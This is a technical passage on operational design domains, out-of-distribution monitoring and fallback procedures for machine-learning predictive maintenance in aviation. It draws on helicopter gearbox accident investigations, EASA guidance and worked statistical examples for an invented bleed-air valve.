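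After the accessory gearbox was changed in October 2008, two of the indicators for the first-stage bearings began to rise. The trend was false, but it looked like the gradual deterioration that HUMS is meant to detect. Jarvis and Sleight discovered the misplaced sensor only because they investigated this trend after the accident. The software also contained incorrect gear ratios, which invalidated every indicator designed to detect patterns of bearing damage in the two planet-gear stages.

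In both cases, the system kept producing numbers in the expected format. A learned model would probably be at least as vulnerable, because it would treat a signal from the new position as if it came from the old one. An ODD that lists the sensor's position can exclude such data, but only if someone updates the aircraft's configuration record when the sensor is moved.

### Faults missing from the training data

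The helicopter G-REDL crashed into the North Sea on 1 April 2009, killing all 16 people on board. A second-stage planet gear had broken from metal fatigue, and the main rotor separated from the aircraft. HUMS vibration analysis or the magnetic chip detectors, which collect metal particles from the gearbox oil, might have given a warning.

The only sign of the fault before the last flight was a particle 2.88 mm long, which an engineer found on a chip detector 36 flying hours before the accident. The particle was steel from the planet gear, but the operator's engineers concluded that it was harmless plating, so they did not open the planet-gear module. They then inspected the detectors whenever the helicopter returned to Aberdeen, but found no more particles.

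G-REDL's vibration data gave no warning. After the accident, GE Aviation analysed the data with a newer method, which models normal vibration across a whole fleet and looks for departures from it. In earlier trials, this method had found more problems than ordinary thresholds had, but the data from G-REDL's second stage fell well within the normal fleet data.

The sensor probably picked up too little of the damage. Bearing vibration is weak and fades with distance, and planet gears are especially hard to monitor because they move around the gearbox. Jarvis and Sleight report that the manufacturer reviewed every case of flaking on the outer track of these bearings between the accident and August 2010 and found no change in vibration in any. A learned model with the same inputs would have had the same difficulty. Checking for unusual inputs would not have helped either, because the inputs were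 normal. The ODD would have had to explicitly exclude this fault from those the model covers.

On 29 April 2016, a similar failure destroyed a related helicopter, an EC 225 LP registered LN-OJF, near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), the main rotor detached without warning after cracks grew undetected below the surface of a second-stage planet gear.

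The designers had assumed that a damaged bearing surface would flake and release enough metal for the chip detectors to find before the gear broke. On LN-OJF, the cracks grew into the gear while the surface released only a little metal. Accident Investigation Board Norway found no malfunction in the chip detection system, but the system caught only 12% of particles from the planet-gear module. If each particle independently had a 12% chance of being caught, the chance of missing all of n particles would be

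0.88ⁿ.

Ten particles would all escape detection 28% of the time, and a 90% chance of detecting at least one would require about 18. Maintenance checks found no magnetic particles during the gearbox's 260 hours on LN-OJF. The board also concluded that the HUMS design could not detect fatigue fractures in these gears.

The certification rules required chip detectors but did not specify how well they had to work, and Accident Investigation Board Norway (2018) recommended that EASA add a performance requirement. An airline that relies on another monitoring system when a model is outside its domain should likewise ask for that system's detection rate for the particular fault.

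Better use of past maintenance data might not have revealed the problem. Fewer than 10% of the second-stage planet gears reached their intended operating time, so workshops had many rejected gears to examine. They recorded indentations, corrosion and pitting, but the manufacturer did not cut open the gears scrapped at overhaul to look for internal cracks. A model trained on those records would have had no reliable examples of internal cracks, however many gears the records covered.

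The gears also differed in their bearings, which came from two suppliers, and the first investigation did not consider this difference. One supplier's design had higher contact stresses and more cases of flaking, and both helicopters had that design in all eight second-stage gears. An ODD that treated the two designs as interchangeable would have left out a parameter that may affect how likely the gear is to fail.

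### Why plausible errors are worse than absurd ones

A wrong but plausible prediction is more dangerous than an impossible one because the planner has no reason to question it. If a model predicts that a valve has −40 flights left, the planner will suspect the data and ask someone to check. If it predicts 180 flights when the valve has 20, the planner may schedule the work for next month.

A model's design can rule out absurd outputs without improving its predictions. The network that Nejjar and colleagues used predicts the fraction of life remaining after the fault begins. It can produce only values between 0 and 1, so its output will look reasonable whatever data it receives. Ürgen and Altınel trained their network with remaining life capped at 125 flights, which also makes believable outputs more likely.

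A missing warning can be even harder to notice. On 24 March 2009, the day before the engineer found the particle on G-REDL, HUMS recorded 667 chip warnings. The data card did not close properly, probably because it was full, so the ground computer displayed none of the warnings. The same fault made the computer show identical start and end times for a day with more than ten hours of rotor running, which was one of the few visible clues that something was wrong.

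A late warning may be useless. On G-REDL's last flight, HUMS recorded another chip warning on the data card about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but the crew had no cockpit indicator for that detector. A test should not count this as a successful detection. The NASA score penalises a prediction that is 30 flights late only about twice as heavily as one that is 30 flights early. That ratio is far too low for a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

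### Why a prediction outside the domain can still be right

The limits of an ODD mark where the evidence for a model ends, and the model may still work beyond them. Zhang and colleagues' original model was wrong by only 128 hours on average for a compressor from an aircraft it had not been trained on. On long flights, Nejjar and colleagues' network trained on medium flights had just 21% more error than one trained on long flights.

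Some predictions outside the domain are accurate, but nobody can tell which ones from the predictions alone. The same compressor model had an average error of 128 hours on one unfamiliar aircraft and 1,952 hours on another, and the airline would have learned which aircraft had the larger error only after removing the compressors. A planner can still treat an alert from outside the domain as a reason to inspect the part, but should not skip an inspection because the model predicts a long remaining life.

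## Detecting that operation has left the domain

A planner can treat predictions from outside the ODD with caution only if the system detects that operation has left the ODD. No single test detects every such case. A query of the component records can find a valve with the wrong part number, but a slow change in an airline's routes may become visible only after weeks of flights. Designers therefore start with simple, exact checks and add statistical tests for what those checks miss. Most of the published experiments use drones, laboratory rigs or simulated engines, so their error rates are only a rough guide for an airline.

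### What EASA asks for

Five objectives in the Concept Paper from EASA concern this kind of monitoring:

- EXP-04: the system can indicate the level of confidence in the constituent's output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty.
- EXP-05: the system can monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06: the system can monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits.
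- EXP-07: the system can monitor whether the confidence in its outputs stays at the specified level.
- EXP-08: the applicant includes the results of the last three in the recorded data.

A supplier can easily meet the part of EXP-05 that concerns ranges, but the part that concerns distributions is harder. Software can check a range on a single flight, but it needs data from many flights to check a distribution. In the invented bleed-air valve example, the ODD allows departures at up to 42 °C, with 97% of them expected to be at or below 35 °C. If the airline moves aircraft to a hot base and 20% of its departures are above 35 °C, every flight can still pass the range check. A monitor that checks only minimum and maximum values will not show that the measured miss rate may no longer apply.

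EXP-06 is difficult for a different reason. A missed worn valve may not be found until the next functional check, which could be 250 days away at the interval the airline wants. Until then, the team can count the alerts and compare them with what the workshop finds in the removed valves, but neither reveals a missed fault.

EASA wants the recorded data to show the nature, time and severity of each deviation, the inputs and outputs leading up to it, and trends over longer periods. The system should therefore store every flag, including those that planners dismissed.

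### Configuration, sensors and missing data

The configuration check comes first because an aircraft with the wrong configuration can produce ordinary readings. It checks the aircraft registration, the valve's serial number and modification, the engine standard, and the sensor and software versions. Each value must be on the permitted list, and a blank entry counts as a failure. In the valve example, this check finds the six valves at modification 0 and any leased aircraft with recorder software 5.0.

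A check of the recorded software version cannot detect that the record is wrong, for example because nobody entered a software change, but the pressure signal can sometimes reveal the error. Version 5.0 averages the pressure, so its readings vary less from one second to the next than those from 5.1 or 5.2. A designer could set a minimum for that variation and treat anything below it as a sign that version 5.0 may be in use.

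The sensor checks use the raw signal. They flag physically impossible values, readings that stay exactly constant during a climb, and jumps too fast for real air pressure. They also count missing readings. For the valve, at most 5% of readings may be missing, and no gap may exceed 10 seconds. The software must count missing readings before it fills the gaps, because the record looks complete afterwards. These checks detect broken sensors and bad connections, but not a sensor whose calibration slowly drifts while its readings stay plausible.

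The ODD also requires a usable record from each valve at least once every 12 flights. This check has to run on a schedule, because a check that runs only when a record arrives will never flag an aircraft that has stopped sending data.

### Range checks with dependent limits

Next, the software compares each numerical parameter with its limits and applies the dependencies, such as the rule that allows departures above 35 °C only for valves with at most 6,000 flights. A valve with 7,200 flights on an aircraft departing at 38 °C is within both individual limits but breaks that rule. Range checks catch every violation of a written limit, and the planner can see which limit was violated. They miss novelties and any unusual combination that no dependency excludes.

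The monitor also has to calculate any quantity the ODD refers to that the sensors don't measure directly. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, needed a drone's height above the ground, but the drone's navigation unit gave height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so they subtracted the terrain height given by an elevation map. Similarly, to check the valve's dust limit, the software has to combine airport weather reports with the record of which aircraft carried the valve.

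The monitor's limits can stop matching those in the approved document if someone changes only one set. Torens and Gupta are developing a tool at DLR to prevent this (*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, 2025). It exports the ODD in OpenODD, a machine-readable format from the car industry, and uses the same file to generate test scenarios and specify the monitor. A maintenance team could do the same with a much simpler file.

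### Distance and density tests

A distance test measures how far a flight lies from the training data as a whole. It usually takes a handful of summary figures per flight, such as average engine speed and average pressure in the climb. If x is the list of those figures for the new flight, μ the list of their averages in the training data, and Σ the matrix that describes how they vary together, the Mahalanobis distance D is given by

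D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Unlike ordinary distance, the Mahalanobis distance, D, accounts for correlations between measurements. Suppose engine speed and the air pressure at the valve's inlet have a correlation of 0.9. On one flight, both are two standard deviations above average, which gives D² = 4.2. On another, speed is two standard deviations below average and pressure is two above, which gives D² = 80. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99% of flights have D² below 9.2. A test with that threshold flags only the second flight, whereas checking the range of each measurement separately would pass both.

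The test can miss unusual flights in two ways. If engines of standards A and B form two separate clusters, a flight halfway between them looks close to the average even though neither standard produces such data. The team should therefore calculate μ and Σ separately for each standard. Adding more figures also makes a single odd one harder to detect. With two uncorrelated figures, one that is four standard deviations off brings D² to about 17, well above the 99% limit. With 20 figures, D² is typically about 35, but the limit has risen to 37.6, so the flight passes.

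A density test instead measures how common a value was in the training data. Torens and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of each image property and chose a threshold beyond which they had too little data to trust the network. Testing properties one at a time is easy to explain, but each added test increases the share of normal flights flagged by mistake. Four independent tests that each flag 1% of normal flights will together flag 3.9%.

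A detector with a good average score can still perform poorly at a particular threshold. Researchers often report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, and also measured the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance had a poor false-positive rate overall, although its AUROC was useful for some kinds of anomaly. The setting is far from maintenance, but a buyer should ask any supplier for the false-positive rate at this detection level.

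### DLR's flight test

The DLR team tested range and distribution monitoring together on a camera system that detects people on an air taxi's landing site. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of the intended position. Geofences (virtual boundaries on a map) kept the drone over the kind of ground shown in the training images. A second monitor measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and number of edges in each image. The system treated a detection as trustworthy only if both monitors accepted the image.

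Torens and colleagues made 12 flights in October 2022 with mannequins on the ground and recorded 6,993 images. They labelled a random sample of 587 images containing 684 objects.

| Images | Precision (share of detections that were correct) | Recall (share of objects detected) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The improvement is large, but its size depends on the choice of flights. Six of the 12 were planned to break a limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. An operation that rarely leaves its ODD would gain much less from the filter. The network missed 13% of the objects inside the ODD, so an output can pass the monitor and still be wrong.

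On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so those three measures would have missed the fault. Only the edge measure clearly separated the blurred images, where its highest value was 0.01, from the others, where its lowest was 0.1. The team had chosen all four measures after interviewing experts on machine perception. Developers of a maintenance monitor could similarly list the ways a recording can go wrong and check that at least one measure reacts to each.

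The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot. The cut-off remains a compromise, because a stricter one improves the accepted results but leaves the user without a result more often.

### The model's own uncertainty

A model can also provide evidence about its own reliability, which is the purpose of EXP-04 and EXP-07. Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and chance in the process itself. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and only this kind suggests that operation has left the domain.

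A common way to estimate both is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, use M networks, each of which predicts a value μₘ and a variance σₘ². If μ* is the average prediction, then

aleatoric uncertainty ≈ (1/M) Σ σₘ², and epistemic uncertainty ≈ (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²,

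where Σ here means the sum over the networks. The second formula measures disagreement. Suppose five networks predict that a part has 175, 178, 180, 182 and 185 flights left. The average is 180 and the standard deviation of the predictions is 3.4 flights. For another part, they predict 60, 140, 150, 240 and 310. The average is again 180, but the standard deviation is 86 flights. A planner who sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart.

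This test can react to unfamiliar patterns that nobody thought to describe in the ODD. However, Mohammadi and colleagues point out that changing an input that had little influence during training may not make the networks disagree. For example, if nearly all the faulty valves came from mild climates, the networks may have learned to ignore temperature and could agree on a wrong answer in extreme heat. The range check therefore has to cover inputs like these.

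Estimating only aleatoric uncertainty is not enough to detect that operation has left the domain. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports good results on the simulated FD001 engines. The model missed one of the 25 engines with at most 30 flights left and raised three false alarms among the engines with more, a rate of 4%. One miss in 25 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17.6% at 95% confidence. All the FD001 engines run at sea level, so the test cannot show whether the model's estimated uncertainty would grow in other conditions.

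Classifiers need the same caution. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) describes a model trained on three health conditions. If the machine develops a fourth, an ordinary classifier will still label it as one of the three. Sensor noise can also cause the classifier to give the wrong label.

### Drift across the fleet

The tests above check one flight at a time. EXP-05 also requires the team to monitor the distribution, which means combining data from many flights. EASA says the applicant's continuous safety assessment should look for, for example, drift in the input distribution from the original ODD assumptions. In a September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they detect data drift after deployment.

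One well-established statistic is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let zₜ be the day's result, expressed as the number of standard deviations above its expected value. The running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

and the system raises a flag when Sₜ exceeds a limit H. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from accumulating. Common values are k = 0.5 and H = 5.

Under the valve's ODD, nine flights in ten should have less than 1% missing data. The airline makes 360 flights a day, so about 36 should have 1% or more, with a standard deviation of 5.7. After a change to the data link, the number rises to 47 a day. Each flight may still be below the 5% limit, in which case no range check fails. But z now averages 1.9, the total grows by about 1.4 a day, and the system raises a flag after four or five days. If the days are independent and roughly normal, a false flag occurs about once in 930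 days.

Drift tests catch gradual and widespread changes. The planner cannot use them to identify which prediction is wrong, and a change on a few aircraft can be too small to detect in the fleet total. If the share of poor recordings doubles on three aircraft, only 1.8 more flights a day across the fleet have poor recordings. That is an increase of 0.3 standard deviations, which is less than k. The team should therefore also run the test for each aircraft. For temperature, it should compare each month with the same month in earlier years so that the test does not flag every summer as drift.

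### When the fault itself looks unusual

All the statistical tests can flag a failing valve on a familiar route as well as a healthy valve on a new one, because both look unusual. This matters more in maintenance than in most other fields, since a system that discards every unusual flight may discard evidence of the faults the airline bought it to find.

An experiment on simulated engines shows how strong this effect can be. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) trained a network to reproduce ordinary engine data and treated a large reproduction error as a sign of a fault. The network detected at least 72.5% of the records from the last 10% of the engines' lives while accepting more than 96% of healthy ones. It is therefore a reasonable fault detector, but as an OOD filter in front of another model it would block most of the records from engines close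 to failure.

Its alerts were also mostly false, with between 20% and 37% correct. Only about 1% of the records came from the end of life, so even a small error rate on the healthy records produced more false alerts than true ones.

Mohammadi and colleagues directly measured the drawbacks of such a filter. Their system uses several networks to predict what a sensor should read, then compares the prediction with the actual reading. If the networks disagree too much, the system reports that the input is out of range. Otherwise, it reports a fault if the difference between prediction and reading exceeds a threshold that adapts to the noise, and reports no conclusion if it doesn't. Several such comparisons run in parallel, each meant to react to certain faults and ignore others. The researchers tested the system with and without the out-of-range rule on a simulated pair of water tanks, a truck's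 exhaust treatment and a car engine.

| System | Reactions to faults it should ignore, without and with the rule | Failures to react to faults it should detect, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | 9.1% and 2.2% | 23.0% and 43.8% |
| Truck exhaust treatment | 4.7% and 4.0% | 64.0% and 72.9% |
| Car engine | 0.7% and 0.4% | 58.0% and 67.3% |

When the system combined all the comparisons, the rule raised the probability of missing a fault by two to three percentage points in each case. The adaptive threshold had already lowered the probability of a false alarm on healthy data, and the rule hardly changed it.

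Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the rule improved diagnosis overall, because their combined error measure fell in all three systems. They also warn that the rule could worsen detection if it suppresses real faults. In maintenance, the warning deserves more weight than the conclusion, because an airline that relies on the model instead of an inspection cares most about the faults that the model never detects. Those faults add nothing to the combined measure, which multiplies the error for each fault by the probability of detecting it.

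### Separating operating conditions from health

The most promising remedy is to apply the OOD test only to quantities that describe how the aircraft is operating, and to leave out those that change when the part wears. For the valve, the test would include air temperature, altitude, engine speed and inlet pressure, but leave out the regulated outlet pressure.

Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, built a fault detector that separates control settings from sensor measurements. Their network receives both but reproduces only the sensor measurements, so a new control setting does not in itself count as an error. A small additional module corrects the prediction for new operating conditions using the control settings but not the sensor measurements. This restriction matters because software that adapts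 to all incoming data can learn to treat a developing fault as normal.

They tested it on two facilities that pump air and water, or air, water and oil, through pipes. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is at best 1. For a gradual air leak, it was 0.62 without adaptation and 0.76 with the new method. A simpler method that adapts to every batch of data scored 0.36, which is worse than no adaptation and fits the warning about learning the fault. For a diverted flow, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.69.

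The results for a blocked air line are less convincing. F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.70, but AUROC stayed at 0.61, so the method did not separate healthy from faulty data any better, and the gain came mainly from a better threshold. This is possibly because the method treats the incoming air flow as a control setting, although a blockage can change it. The same could happen with the valve if a fault affected the inlet pressure. An engineer who knows the bleed system should therefore decide which group each signal belongs to.

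A related approach compares flights only with others in similar conditions. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) separates the operating condition from the state of health and considers conditions that were absent from training. It assumes that the set of operating modes is fixed and that the current mode is always known, which suits a machine with three speeds better than an aircraft climbing through changing weather. *CruiseBench* (2026) restricts engine predictions to cruise, because sensors respond differently in climb and descent and a model could otherwise benefit from recognising the flight phase. The valve model uses only part of the climb for the same purpose, but it cannot detect a fault that appears only in another phase.

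Another option is to give unknown faults a category of their own. In ultrasonic metal welding, *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026) left a damaged tool out of the known categories. The method flagged every case of the damaged tool and correctly classified 94% of the known conditions. Conditions vary far more in flight than in welding, so a similar method on aircraft would probably confuse new conditions, such as new routes, with new faults more often.

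Software can also leave the decision to a person. *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (2026) uses the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, to find when the data changed. It then shows an operator how much each sensor contributed to the model's output before and after the change. If a similar reading now has a very different effect, the operator may investigate further and stop the machine. This approach uses knowledge the software lacks, such as a recent change of supplier, but someone must have time to look at each case.

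Another check that takes almost no extra work is to compare the valves on an aircraft's two engines, since both fly through the same air on the same day. If both valves look unusual, the route or the recorder is the more likely cause. If only one does, a fault in that valve or its sensor is more likely.

For the bleed-air valve, two separate monitors make more sense than one combined score:

| Operating conditions | Outlet pressure | What the team can infer |
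|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Usual | The evidence for the model applies |
| Inside the ODD | Unusual | The valve may have a fault, perhaps one the model does not know |
| Outside the ODD | Usual | The model has no support, even if it predicts a healthy valve |
| Outside the ODD | Unusual | Either the conditions or a fault could be the cause |

Only the operating-conditions monitor decides whether the valve is outside its domain. An unusual outlet pressure should never cancel an alert.

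### False flags in the bleed-valve fleet

Suppose the statistical monitor assesses each flight once and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. With 360 flights a day, that makes 3.6 false flags a day, or about 1,300 a year, and planners would soon stop taking the monitor's flags seriously.

The team can require three flags in the same aircraft's last five flights. If flights are independent, the probability that a normal flight completes such a pattern is

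10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985.

Across 360 flights a day, this happens about once in 280 days.

The rule delays detection. If the monitor flags every flight after a real exit, the third flag comes two flights after the first, or about eight hours later at six flights a day. This delay is negligible for a valve that wears out over 300 flights. It can be much longer if the monitor flags only half of the flights outside the domain. The first five flights then have a 97% chance of producing at least one flag, but only a 50% chance of producing at least three.

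This calculation assumes that flights are independent, but consecutive flights of one aircraft share its sensors, its base and often its weather. Suppose the monitor still flags 1% of normal flights, but after a flagged flight the next one has a 50% chance of a flag too. The probability of three in a row is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%. The fleet would meet the rule at least 0.9 times a day, compared with once in 280 days. To find the real rate, the team should run the monitor on several months of normal flights, in their original order, from aircraft not used to set the thresholds.

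A rate of 1% may also be optimistic. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tested four detectors of small blade damage on drones. At a threshold that caught 80% of the damage, the best detector raised false alarms in 20.4% of healthy cases, compared with 55.1% for CUSUM. At a threshold that caught 95%, even the best had a false-alarm rate of 69.4%. The paper also reports that the system caught 81.2% of the smaller damage and 93% of the larger at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the others, so a buyer should ask how a supplier chose the threshold and the test data. At a false-alarm rate of 20.4%, the airline would have 73 false flags a day, and 22 flights a day would still meet the three-in-five rule.

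The rule should apply only to the statistical tests. A valve at modification 0 is outside the ODD from its first flight, and waiting for two more flights adds no information.

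## Choosing the fallback and returning the model to use

Once a monitor detects that a valve or an aircraft has left the ODD, a fallback has to protect the aircraft until the model is back in use. The team should choose this fallback before the model enters service, because it needs mechanics, test equipment and the authority's agreement. An automated car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in a safe place, but an airliner whose valve has no valid score is usually scheduled to fly again that day.

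### What takes over from the model

EASA expects applicants to combine several measures against data from outside the domain. These include the monitor, functions that keep the constituent working as intended outside the ODD, and functions that keep the whole system safe outside the OD. The intended function is no longer possible outside the OD, so EASA relies on alerts and procedures there. In maintenance, the procedure will nearly always be a task for a mechanic.

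The Concept Paper also describes an extra layer of protection, called AI safety risk mitigation, for applicants who cannot fully meet the objectives on explainability and learning assurance. Under objective SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk calls for this layer. It is more likely to be needed when the AI level is higher or the function is more critical. For SRM-02, the paper suggests monitoring the output, making the AI-based system passive and recovering through a traditional backup.

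EASA does not let this layer compensate for gaps in the safety assessment. A supplier therefore can't skip analysing domain exits just because the old check is still in the manual. The supplier has to show in the assessment that mechanics can carry out that check in time.

For a maintenance model, making the system passive means stopping its output from changing any due date. Hiding the score is not enough, because the planning software may still hold the longer interval. EASA also suggests letting users switch the function off, and in maintenance the same switch should restore the old interval. The backup may also need to be independent of the ML constituent, since a pressure threshold cannot replace a model if both rely on the same failed pressure sensor.

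Under four more objectives, HF-31 to HF-34, the system should diagnose the failure, propose a solution, help the user carry it out and tell the user that it keeps a log. EASA adds that users need to know how long the repair will take, which affects the choice of fallback. A planner can wait for a one-day data outage to end, but a nine-month retraining project requires rescheduling the fleet. Under HF-33, the system carries out its proposal once the user confirms it, for example by creating 40 work orders. Ordinary planning software could do the same, which would keep the fallback separate from the failed system.

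In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai and colleagues match architectural measures to categories of data. The right-hand column applies some of these measures to the invented bleed-air valve.

| Data | Measure | Valve example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the constituent's domain, outside the model's | Filter, mask or replace the input, or switch to another function | Software fills a six-second gap before the record reaches the model |
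| Outside the constituent's domain | Detect the input in the wider system and switch to a function without machine learning | A valve at modification 0 gets the 500-flight check |
| Inlier, which only appears to be inside because of an error | Cross-check against a different or independent input | Software compares the valve's flight count with the aircraft's log |
| Novelty, which a missing parameter would have excluded | Monitor the output range and switch over if the output leaves it | A new seal changes the scores, but they stay between 0 and 1 |
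| Inside the domain, where the model performs poorly | Detect the region and switch over | Valves on one engine standard keep the old check |

The novelty row shows the limits of this approach. Kaakai and colleagues warn that a monitor may be unable to detect novelties in operation, and that the system can then recover only if the output leaves its range. A failure probability never leaves its range, so a model that outputs one could not recover this way. Replacing input values also needs strict limits in maintenance, because a plausible substitute can hide the reading that would have revealed the fault.

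### The available fallbacks

If the only problem is a lost transmission, the airline should first try to recover the data. FAA guidance allows for aircraft that store data on board and fill the gap later. Aviation authorities agree changes to the MSG-3 method through the International Maintenance Review Board Policy Board (IMRBPB). Its *Amendment to IP180 to clarify system features to be certified* (2021) includes a Boeing proposal to make the airline responsible for collecting data another way when transmission fails. In the valve example, a mechanic can prevent the exit by downloading the recordings within 12 flights.

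Otherwise, the airline can choose among five fallbacks:

| Fallback | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Original interval | The fault develops slowly and mechanics can still do the old check | Many aircraft may already be overdue |
| Fixed threshold or physics-based model | The sensors still work and engineers understand how the fault changes the readings | It may cover only some faults |
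| One-off inspection | Few aircraft are affected, or the exit will be short | It does not cover faults that start afterwards |
| Operating restriction | A limit on use makes a failure less serious or brings conditions back inside the ODD | Dispatchers and crews have to apply it on every flight |
| Removal from service | A failure could be catastrophic and no inspection is possible in time | The airline loses the aircraft until mechanics have checked it |

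The original interval is the natural first choice because the authority has already accepted it. The FAA says that missing data may force an operator back to the classic task, which a technician does without health monitoring. This is easier the more of the task the airline has kept. Rajamani gives the example of an engine whose magnetic chip detectors need inspection every 100 flight hours. With an automatic oil debris monitor, mechanics might inspect them every 500 hours, which Rajamani calls a hybrid task, or not at all. The hybrid task keeps the tools and skills in regular use. If the inspections have stopped entirely, the airline may have to return to a task card that nobody has followed for years.

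Rajamani also reports that MSG-3 now accepts health monitoring only as a replacement for all or part of a classic task. SAE International created its 2025 standard on airworthiness credit partly because of the need for systems without a classic backup. Such a system has no old interval to return to, so its designers have to create the fallback.

A fixed threshold can be ready immediately, but it rarely detects every fault the model could. Suppose new recorder software averages the valve's pressure over several seconds. A limit on average pressure could still reveal a blocked sensing line, but not the rapid oscillations of a worn seal. The threshold could then help decide which valves mechanics check first, but not replace the checks.

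The airline could restrict operations by forbidding dispatch with one engine's bleed supply inoperative if the valve on the other engine has no valid score, so that a single failure cannot remove both supplies. It could also move an aircraft away from a hot base, which would return a valve to the ODD on the next flight if only temperature had put it outside. But a valve with 45 dusty departures in its last 500 flights would stay outside until enough of those departures dropped out of the 500-flight window.

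In the most serious cases, the operator has little choice of fallback. In the invented tail-rotor example, the bearing seizes 160 hours after a mechanic could first feel the roughness. If a mechanic found it smooth 90 hours ago, and did not miss anything, at least 70 hours remain. If the model had replaced the check and nobody has felt the bearing for 400 hours, the operator cannot assume that any time remains, and the helicopter must stay on the ground until a mechanic has checked the bearing.

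### When the fleet is already overdue

Maintenance credit creates a problem of its own, because an aircraft may be well past its old limit when the model drops out. In the invented valve example, suppose the airline installs recorder software 5.3 on all 60 aircraft overnight. The ODD permits only 5.1 and 5.2, so the whole fleet leaves the domain. If the aircraft are spread evenly over the 1,500-flight interval, the number past the old limit of 500 is

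60 × (1 − 500/1,500) = 40.

Mechanics can check both valves on five aircraft a day, so checking the 40 aircraft takes eight days. The last one makes 48 more flights before its check. About two more aircraft pass 500 flights during those eight days, and checking them takes a ninth day.

Applying the 500-flight limit immediately would ground two thirds of the fleet. The airline therefore needs a grace period, which it should agree with its authority when it obtains the credit. The Concept Paper gives no formula for one. The nearest parallel is the procedure for unsafe conditions under Part 21, the European certification rules. In EASA's summary, that procedure includes setting a compliance time for the required action.

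The grace period has to come from the time between a detectable fault and failure. The valve's faults take at least 300 flights to develop, so 48 flights may look easily acceptable. But a low score does not show that a valve has no wear. It shows only that the valve will probably pass its check for the next 100 flights. A valve halfway through its decline, with 150 flights left, could correctly receive a low score. The last valid score therefore supports at most 100 flights, and the airline needs

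u + g ≤ h,

where u is the number of flights between the last valid score and the discovery of the exit, g the number from discovery to the check, and h the prediction horizon. The ODD requires a usable record at least every 12 flights, so with prompt discovery the total is at most 12 + 48 = 60. That leaves a margin of 40 flights.

Late detection or slow checks can quickly use up the margin. If the configuration record is wrong and nobody notices the new software for ten days, u is at least 60 and the total is at least 108. If staff check two aircraft a day, the backlog takes 20 days, or 120 flights, to clear. At three a day, it takes 14 days, and the total of 96 flights is only just acceptable.

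Some of the last valid scores will have been wrong, since even 30 detections out of 30 leave a possible miss rate of 9.5%. The airline accepted that risk when it took the maintenance credit, and taking the model out of use does not increase it. Planners can reduce it by first checking the valves with the highest or oldest scores, then those with the most flights since their last check, where any fault the model missed has had the longest time to develop.

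This justification fails if the last scores were never valid. Suppose the workshop discovers that a new seal wears in a way the model cannot detect. A valve with that seal that was last checked 1,200 flights ago could be at any stage of its decline, so neither the 100 nor the 300 flights provide any assurance. The airline would have to check such valves first, probably before their next flights, and could justify any delay only by other protection, such as a working supply from the other engine.

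MSG-3 allows credit only for non-safety tasks, and the IMRBPB paper also excludes non-safety tasks that cover candidate certification maintenance requirements. A late check on a non-safety task mainly puts the schedule at risk. An airline that obtains credit for a safety task in another way should not expect the same tolerance for late checks.

With the 1,500-flight interval, mechanics normally check one aircraft about every four days, so five a day is roughly 20 times their usual rate. The airline also has to keep enough test sets calibrated and enough mechanics trained for a task they now seldom do. It needs spare valves in stock, because planners normally need 60 flights to arrange a part and a slot, which is too long for a valve that has just failed its check. If 30 in 526 valves fail, as assumed earlier, about five of the 80 valves on the 40 aircraft will fail.

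### Making the backlog smaller

A shorter credit reduces the exposure. The figures below assume five aircraft checks a day.

| Interval in flights | Valve checks a year | Aircraft past 500 flights | Furthest past the old limit | Days to clear | Extra flights for the last aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 350 | 20 | 250 flights | 4 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 263 | 30 | 500 flights | 6 | 36 |
| 1,500 | 175 | 40 | 1,000 flights | 8 | 48 |

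An interval of 1,000 flights keeps three quarters of the saving in checks and halves the longest overrun. The number of overdue aircraft falls by only a quarter, so the main benefit is that no valve goes as long without a check. For a new model with little service experience, 1,000 flights seems the better starting point.

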